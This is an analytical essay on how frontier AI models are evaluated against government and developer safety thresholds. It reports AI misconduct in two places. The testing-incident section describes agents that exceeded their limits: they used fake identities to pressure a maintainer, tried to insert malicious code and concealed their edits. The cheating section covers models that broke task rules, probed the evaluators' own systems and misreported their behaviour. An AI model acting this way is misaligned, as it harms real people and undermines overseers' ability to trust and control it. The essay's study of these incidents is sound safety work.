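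The institute wants to work with frontier developers and others on best practice, which "could later inform formal technical standards". It is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for those developers.

Voluntary British guidance could become something an auditor checks in another country, because SB 53 and the audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues both rely partly on outside standards and industry best practice. The guidance would be partly independent, since a public body would have helped write it, but developers would have helped too.

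A standard for good practice is different from a limit on harm. For example, a standard might specify how to isolate a dangerous model during testing, and an auditor could check that a company had done so. The auditor would still have no public limit on how much the model may help someone build a weapon.

### The US agreements and the June order

The US government moved away from testing AI models, then returned to it. President Trump revoked Biden-era rules that made developers share safety test results, and CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute. Then, on 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Officials said they had renegotiated agreements from the Biden years. Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) names the immediate cause as Mythos, a model Anthropic had kept from the public because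 of its skill at finding software flaws.

One published result from the centre resembles the British ones. In July the centre and UK AISI jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models. That comparison is at least as useful for tracking a rival country's progress as for judging whether the model is dangerous.

Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a separate process, with its own criterion, in which developers of "covered frontier models" may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that the order does not require licensing or approval.

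Thirty days is a short time for difficult tests. By UK AISI's 2024 estimates, the first two tiers would take two to four weeks if staff did them one after the other. If a model did worryingly well in both, they would have little or no time left for full red teaming or an uplift study, which take several more weeks.

The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the administration was negotiating voluntary release standards with companies in early July. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft. Forlini (2026) reported that day in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Around the start of September, the radio station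 WDEZ reported that the administration had finalised the details of what it described as voluntary cybersecurity tests.

The public therefore knows that the government tests hacking ability and that the NSA decides which models to cover. It doesn't know where the NSA sets the cutoff, what the tests involve, or whether any score would lead the government to object to a release.

### What a secret criterion offers the public

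A secret criterion can still protect people. Spies and military hackers may know which systems are easiest to attack and which techniques criminals have yet to discover, and a published test could give criminals that knowledge. Developers also can't train a model to pass a test they never see.

That last benefit is doubtful here, because the companies have seen at least a draft of the framework. Outside researchers, voters and competitors who weren't present haven't seen it. Companies may also have argued for changes at the August meeting, and no outsider can tell whether the limit became weaker as a result. The public therefore can't verify that the criterion is independent, even though it has an official author.

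Suppose the framework said that a model may succeed in no more than one in five attacks on a small company's network, and officials later raised this to one in two to help an American developer. Customers would notice nothing, because the company would release its model on time either way. They couldn't be sure that the government had tested the model, since testing is voluntary. A declared threshold may be too lenient, but people can read it and complain.

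The secrecy matters more because the government can influence releases. In June it used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before allowing them back. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. In a letter published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories, they warned that rules shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and lead to regulatory capture. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework because it was working on its own AI laws.

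The signatories accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts. Withholding only those parts is the most sensible answer to the security argument. Officials could publish the harm they want to prevent, the level at which they would object and how they would decide, and keep the attack techniques and test questions secret. A criminal would learn very little from a sentence such as "a novice should not be able to shut down a hospital network". UK AISI also needs sensitive information for its threat scenarios, yet it publishes its general methods and many of its scores.

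The administration has been more open about what it expects companies to do for themselves. In October, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed a voluntary document from the White House and leading developers as a path towards self-regulation. Outsiders can examine the promises in that document, but not the standard the government uses for its own tests.

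### The EU AI Office's power to evaluate

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it under Article 92 of the AI Act. UK AISI lacks this power. The Office can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

The Office can use this power for two purposes, each with a different criterion. One is to check whether a company is complying with the Act when the company's documents don't settle the question. If the company follows the Code of Practice, the Office could end up testing a model against the company's own threshold, though it could also reject the company's justification for that threshold.

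The Office may also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criterion here comes from the Act, which defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This independent definition of harm is much broader than California's, but it sets no numerical threshold. The Office would have to decide how large an effect is too large, and a company facing a fine would have a strong incentive to contest that decision in court.

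The Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. About a month later, EU regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had recently disclosed incidents during testing. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of its own yet, so it is too early to say how strict it will be.

Other institutes differ more in the harms they study than in the limits they apply. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, while the UK's led the tests for hacking. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and cared less about the scores. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first guidance on good testing from the institutes' international network, which finished it in July 2026.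 Shared methods would make results easier to compare between countries, but each government would still have to choose its own limit.

### When agents under test attacked real people

Running dangerous-capability tests can itself cause harm. In July 2026, while comparing an old cyber range with a new one, UK AISI ran seven models through them 122 times in total. To see what the models could do at their best, staff let them use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both were common practice among evaluators.

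On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Colleagues soon found that an agent had tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the agents had been misbehaving on and off for up to three days.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. So Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, or about 3%. These rates are a weak guide to everyday use because filters were missing and, in some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But in other runs Mythos 5 overstepped even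 though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 researched the open-source project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Another agent left public offers to cooperate and accounts that later agents found and used.

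The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. It admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided only because people were alert, as there was no technical barrier to stop the agent. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. The institute also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that detecting incidents afterwards "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

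UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its work by 1 October. For about two months, the UK government therefore had less capacity to test the kind of attack it was most worried about. AISI also planned to have METR, an external evaluator, review the incident, which is unusual for a government evaluator.

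Compliance reviews have the advantage of avoiding this risk, because the evaluator only reads a company's documents. But someone still has to run the tests reported in those documents. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and blamed a misconfigured environment belonging to an outside evaluator. It stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks. Testing capable agents carries this risk regardless of whose threshold the evaluator uses, and one evaluator's mistake can cause others to lose access.

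The institute also learned from the accident that a model might deceive strangers to finish a task. The range was designed to measure whether a model could hack a network, and a capability threshold would have recorded only that. The institute followed up with simulations, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

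It also investigated whether Mythos 5 had known that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's written reasoning suggests it thought no real people were involved.

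## Whether declared thresholds are clear, stable and comparable enough to test

An external evaluator can check a model against its developer's threshold only if outsiders can tell where the threshold lies and it stays in place long enough to test. Comparing two developers also requires thresholds that cover similar dangers in similar terms.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues from the research group SaferAI compared twelve companies' safety frameworks with practice in other hazardous industries and scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria. For every score, they quoted the relevant passages and explained their reasoning. Anthropic got the highest total, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

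Most of the companies use loose phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. They think the frameworks work better for helping companies learn than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

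Companies could improve a lot by copying each other's best practices, but this would help less with thresholds. A developer that adopted the best-scoring practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that covers thresholds. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it tolerates.

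These percentages depend on a benchmark that the companies didn't choose. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was also the lead author of the paper that supplied the benchmark. A developer loses marks for rejecting numerical risk limits, even if its capability thresholds are precise. It can also lose marks for having no chief risk officer, which has little to do with whether an outsider can apply its thresholds. Cohere's framework deals mainly with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, so part of its low score reflects the framework's different purpose.

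The researchers also scored what companies had written rather than what they did, and checked whether commitments were present more than how good they were. The totals therefore can't show that one developer is safer than another. The finding about loose wording is more reliable, because readers can check the quoted passages without accepting aviation as a model.

Some companies keep their thresholds flexible on purpose. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. xAI relies more on numbers, but describes them as thresholds it "may utilize". In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. It had found that its most accurate tests changed often, and worried that predefined ones might miss new risks or be too strict. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*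 (2026), Anthropic still couldn't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

These are reasonable concerns about tests that may soon be out of date. They also mean an outsider has to choose a test, and the company can then object that it was the wrong one.

### Four thresholds for biological weapons

Biological weapons are good for comparison because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have a threshold for them. Anthropic's wording below comes from version 3.4 of its policy. OpenAI's comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it was still applying in September 2026. Google DeepMind's and Meta's wording is as METR recorded it in December 2025, and either company may have changed it since.

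| Company | Whom the model helps | Operative words | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | It can "significantly help" them create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors with basic relevant training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
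| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Help that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill | It would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as these groups "consistently" carrying out complex laboratory protocols | Whatever else is available |

Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a higher threshold, for help with new kinds of weapons. Meta's phrase defines its critical level, at which it will stop development if it can't reduce the risk.

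The four companies are worried about much the same thing, a model that helps people with limited skills or resources do something that now requires experts. But they don't quantify "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe", and their comparisons differ.

### Applying one test result to all four

A hypothetical study shows how much the differences matter. An evaluator recruits 900 science graduates and asks them to do a harmless version of the laboratory work needed to make a known pathogen. One group of 300 has only the tools available in 2021, a second has a rival company's public model, and a third has the new model under test.

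| Group | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 12 of 300 | 4% |
| Rival's public model | 33 of 300 | 11% |
| New model | 36 of 300 | 12% |

The new model triples the success rate compared with the tools of 2021 (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 5.7 times). Compared with the rival's model, the ratio is about 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7), so there may be no difference.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model probably crosses the "High" threshold, because the comparison is fixed at 2021 and a threefold increase is hard to call meaningless. OpenAI could still argue that the model hardly "enables" the novices, since 88% of them failed. The company sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but its framework doesn't include those scores. An internal group then decides by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

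Whether a model meets this Anthropic threshold depends on what the model is compared with, which the company hasn't specified. For its higher threshold, it gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example. A threefold increase over the tools of 2021 looks significant, but an increase of one percentage point over a rival's model doesn't. A reviewer would also need evidence about how novices would obtain materials and use the weapon, since the threshold covers more than laboratory work.

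**Google DeepMind.** The result isn't enough for a verdict, because this threshold concerns risk. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, one in 1,000 of those that manage the laboratory work completes the rest, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The new model adds eight percentage points to the laboratory success rate, so it adds about eight expected deaths a year:

10 × 0.08 × 1/1,000 × 10,000 = 8

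"Expected harm at severe scale" could mean that the expected number of deaths must be large, in which case eight is probably too few. It could also mean that the attack must be severe, in which case any increase in its expected death toll could count.

The model probably stays below Meta's critical threshold. A rival's model already gives almost the same help, so the new one doesn't "uniquely" enable anything, and a 12% success rate isn't consistent. It might still reach Meta's high or moderate levels, which depend on how much a model helps.

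A larger study wouldn't settle these differences. The evaluator would still have to choose a comparison for Anthropic's threshold and an interpretation of Google DeepMind's, and either company could reject that choice. The verdict would then depend partly on the evaluator's own definition, which testing against declared thresholds was supposed to avoid.

### What turns on "uniquely enable"

Meta's phrase has a sensible argument behind it. Attackers can use any available tool, so a model that offers nothing new may add little risk. Holding it back would deny people its benefits without making them much safer.

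However, the threshold then depends on what other companies do. In the invented study, the first company to release a model with an 11% or 12% success rate might cross the threshold, but a later company with an equally capable model would not. If the first company then withdrew its model, the second would become the only model with that capability, without having changed. An evaluator would have to keep testing every alternative, including its safeguards. If the rival's model refused most dangerous requests in ordinary use, its 11% success rate would overstate what attackers could already get from it. Comparing each model with the ones before it also invites the "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases add up to a large risk without any one of them crossing the threshold.

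OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it decided which dangers to track, but gave 2021 as an example of a baseline year. A fixed year makes the threshold much more stable, because a rival's release in 2026 can't raise it, but the tools of 2021 get harder to recreate every year. Most participants will have used chatbots, and an evaluator would have to keep AI-written answers out of their search results. An evaluator can address these problems in the study's design, whereas a moving baseline leaves the threshold itself uncertain.

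### When OpenAI's model reached "Critical"

A threshold can lead a company to act even when its wording is imprecise. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. Two days later, it released GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

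One way to meet the threshold is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

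One browser and one operating system may or may not count as evidence about "many" systems. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a company in a hurry could have used the ambiguity to delay the finding.

The framework's rule about what happens next is also hard to check. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. After a separate incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, then held back its largest training run until 28 August while smaller work continued under stricter controls. A reviewer would have to decide whether pausing some work counts as halting development, and whether the duty to halt began on 7 August or only when OpenAI was sure.

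The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to obtain prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but the framework does not indicate whether 91.5% is sufficient. Astra also had other protections, including classifiers and monitoring, so no single figure could show whether its safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, had already called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

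### Dangers that only some companies track

However precise a company's thresholds are, evaluators can't use them to test for a danger the company leaves out. The table uses the same versions as the earlier comparison. "Research" means that OpenAI studies the danger but has set no threshold for it.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
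| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Research | Yes | No |
| Hacking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models acting against their developers' wishes | Yes | Research | Yes | No |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | No |

If an evaluator found that a Meta model could automate most AI research, the model would not cross any threshold in Meta's framework. A finding about manipulation would matter under Google DeepMind's framework but not under the other three. The differences are greater outside these four companies. G42's initial list covers biological threats and hacking, while Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation and insecure code.

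A company may address a danger without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic, for example, deals with some other harms through its usage policy. But the frameworks are weak on dangers nobody has listed yet. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for such dangers.

OpenAI has filled some of its gaps in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California's and the EU's legal requirements. The framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and gives no levels for it. It gives three levels for loss of control, but most of that work is exploratory too.

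The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the newer document starts at more than 50 deaths, as California's law does. Yet the threshold for helping novices make biological weapons is almost word for word the same in both. Keeping that threshold is consistent if it was already strict enough for the smaller harm, but a reviewer would need OpenAI's risk estimates to confirm that.

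An evaluator who reports that OpenAI "complied with its safety framework" also has to specify which of the two frameworks they mean. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer one, it called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but it designates the newer one as its framework under California's law. Anthropic, too, handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents.

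Some developers have no thresholds to test against. By December 2025, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, according to METR, but none of the twelve published frameworks came from a Chinese developer. If a developer has no framework, evaluators must either compare its models with others, as the UK and US institutes did with China's Kimi K3, or use an independent limit. Relying entirely on declared thresholds would place the fewest demands on companies that had made the weakest commitments.

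### How Anthropic's thresholds have changed

Anthropic's policy is the best documented example of how thresholds change, because the company has published its reasons for most changes. Anthropic issued two revisions in 2025 and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research has been especially unstable. In March 2025, the company split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling that level out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

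Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced both levels with one based on the higher level. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, points out that this also removed a promise. Under the old policy, if a model reached the lower level, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" at the remaining threshold, but Anthropic doesn't promise to make one.

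The remaining threshold changed twice more. It initially referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools doubled it back to normal. Under the July wording, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, despite the tools' large effect. It reasons that the threshold should catch AI improvement that feeds on itself, whereas a steady trend may simply continue. An evaluator working in June could have concluded in good faith that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

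The February rewrite also made a larger change. It dropped Anthropic's description of its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to hacking, without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. The rewrite added a category for sabotage by AI systems and introduced the risk reports that METR has reviewed.

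Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping the implied promise to pause. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This second reason is somewhat persuasive. It applies to every declared threshold that would burden the developer once crossed, and it is also a good argument for letting someone else decide whether a model has crossed one.

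### What OpenAI dropped in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its Preparedness Framework, leaving only "High" and "Critical". It said the lower levels had played no practical part in its preparedness work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, argued that they had still helped people think about how capable different models were. The change left outsiders with less warning that a model was approaching "High", though it didn't weaken a safeguard.

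The same revision moved persuasion out of the framework and made nuclear and radiological threats a research category. OpenAI argued that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information, and that physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material would remain. Only the second argument is a reason to think the danger is smaller, since the first is about how hard the danger is to measure.

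In August 2026, OpenAI announced another revision. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that more capable models had made internal training and testing riskier, so the company needed an approach that "extends beyond" its current framework. OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring and strengthened the isolation of its research systems. In this case, the company was adding protections in response to specific evidence: an incident and a new model's test results.

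### Promises that depend on rivals

Under its framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that reducing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

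Anyone can check whether OpenAI has made an announcement. Comparing its safeguards with a rival's is much harder, because an evaluator would need good access to both companies. The requirement to remain more protective is still valuable, since it stops OpenAI from using the clause to lower its safeguards to its rival's level or below.

Anthropic's exception was narrow at first. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading towards imminent catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Both versions started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken, whereas the 2026 policy starts from a lower level of safeguards and adds stronger ones under certain conditions.

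Anthropic now makes three commitments that depend on its competitors, two of which apply to models able to automate AI research:

- If Anthropic clearly has the lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. It will delay development if necessary.
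- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Promises to strengthen safeguards once a competitor has done so could start a race towards better safety, or leave every company waiting for another to move first. If two companies are level and each makes this promise, neither acts, and both can still pass a compliance review.

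An evaluator inside one company also can't tell whether most of these conditions apply, because that requires knowing what rivals are developing and how well they protect it. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement. A government institute with access to several developers would be better able to check, though it might be unable to publish what it learned.

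### Telling learning from retreat

Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds. A threshold written in 2023 reflects what people knew then, and keeping a bad one wastes effort on the wrong danger. In 2024, Anthropic changed its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint for further testing. It had concluded that the abilities it originally specified didn't justify the next level of safeguards.

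Williams and Freund extend this defence to the 2026 rewrite. They were initially negative about it, but decided that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and noted that it kept its existing safeguards. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding transparency.

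The reason for revising a threshold matters more than whether it goes up or down. New evidence that a capability is less dangerous than expected can justify a higher threshold. Competitors' carelessness may explain why a company would accept more risk, but it doesn't make the capability less dangerous. Accepting more risk is a decision about what to tolerate, and the public has as much interest in that decision as the company does. Anthropic was open about this in February, when its main argument was about competition.

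Timing is also evidence, because a company that raises a threshold just as its models approach it deserves more suspicion than one that does so years earlier. Anthropic's removal of its lower research threshold looks bad because it came two weeks after the company had struggled to rule out that its model had crossed it. In partial defence, a complete rewrite of the policy was probably under way well before then, and Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports because it no longer wanted to rely on those subjective judgements alone. The reports may give outsiders more information than a simple "not crossed", but they don't commit Anthropic to keeping the risk below a particular level.

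Published reasons help only if they are specific. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and argued that outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening without change logs that give reasons. Anthropic publishes a change log and, for many versions, a marked-up copy. But when it revised the threshold on novel biological weapons in May 2026, it explained only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", and did not say what it had learned.

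Evaluators could test the effect of a revision by applying both the old and new thresholds to the next model a company releases. Statistical agencies sometimes do something similar, publishing old and new series side by side for a while after changing how they measure something. If the model stayed below the new threshold but would have crossed the old one, the company would have to explain why the difference was acceptable. This would work well for a threshold with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 tools. If a threshold used a phrase such as "significantly help", the evaluator might be unable to reach a clear verdict under either version.

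## How the choice of criterion changes what gets measured

Evaluators who test against a developer's declared threshold spend their time and money on the few dangers that developers track, and on models that may be near the threshold. A developer can proceed most easily if the evaluator finds that the model is below the threshold. Much of the testing therefore goes into supporting that finding.

An evaluator who doesn't rely on developers' thresholds can study dangers that no company tracks and models whose developers have made no commitments, but there may be no one who has agreed to act on the results.

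### Persuasion after OpenAI stopped tracking it

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so a model could no longer cross a threshold there by being very persuasive. UK AISI continued to study persuasion with academics from Oxford, Stanford and other universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants, on how well 19 language models could persuade people on 707 political issues. It also assesses the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

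Giving some of the models extra training in persuasion raised their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. These increases are relative, so if an ordinary conversation moved someone's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would make that about 15 points. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. Training and prompting worked by getting models to supply more information, but where they increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

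A test against a developer's threshold could easily have missed both findings. Developers usually test the model they are about to release, but this study suggests that someone could retrain a less advanced model to be more persuasive. A test that measured only changes of opinion would also have missed the loss of accuracy.

The study appeared in *Science*, but it didn't oblige OpenAI to do anything. It is more relevant to Google DeepMind, which has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and to companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to assess the risk of manipulation. OpenAI may also have kept measuring persuasion privately.

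### Cheating on the UK's hacking tests

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that cheating affected all its capability tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The institute's hacking puzzles limit what a model may do. A language model monitored each attempt and marked any action that broke the limits. Staff compared its judgements with examples of cheating they had identified by hand.

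All five models in the analysis cheated in some attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, each based on 475 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

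If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval is 11.3% to 17.5% for GPT-5.4 and 5.7% to 10.6% for Mythos Preview, so their rates probably differ. Models next to each other in the table are too close to rank. The true rates may all be higher, because the monitor can miss cases.

Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. In one test, which staff had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Asking the models about their behaviour was not a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The US institute has had the same problem, which Hamin and Edelman describe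 in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* on its research blog.

This finding, a forbidden shortcut in a puzzle, does not appear to cross any threshold in either developer's framework. OpenAI's work on loss of control is mostly exploratory, and Anthropic's threshold for sabotage concerns actions that could contribute to a catastrophe, which are far more serious.

The criterion determines how an evaluator treats attempts in which a model cheats. An evaluator testing against a hacking threshold removes them from the score, because a model that finds the answer online looks like a better hacker than it is. For someone worried about AI systems that ignore their instructions, the same attempts are the main result.

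### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Length means how long the task would take a human expert, so a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself is usually much faster. The measure began as neither a developer's threshold nor a definition of harm.

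METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to attempt well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is:

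P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the time an expert takes to do it, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon would be two hours.

The average hides a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are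 tenfold increases.

METR first used the measure to judge dangers it had chosen itself. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement with respect to automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and survives outside human control.

By the following summer, models were outgrowing the tests. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

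| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

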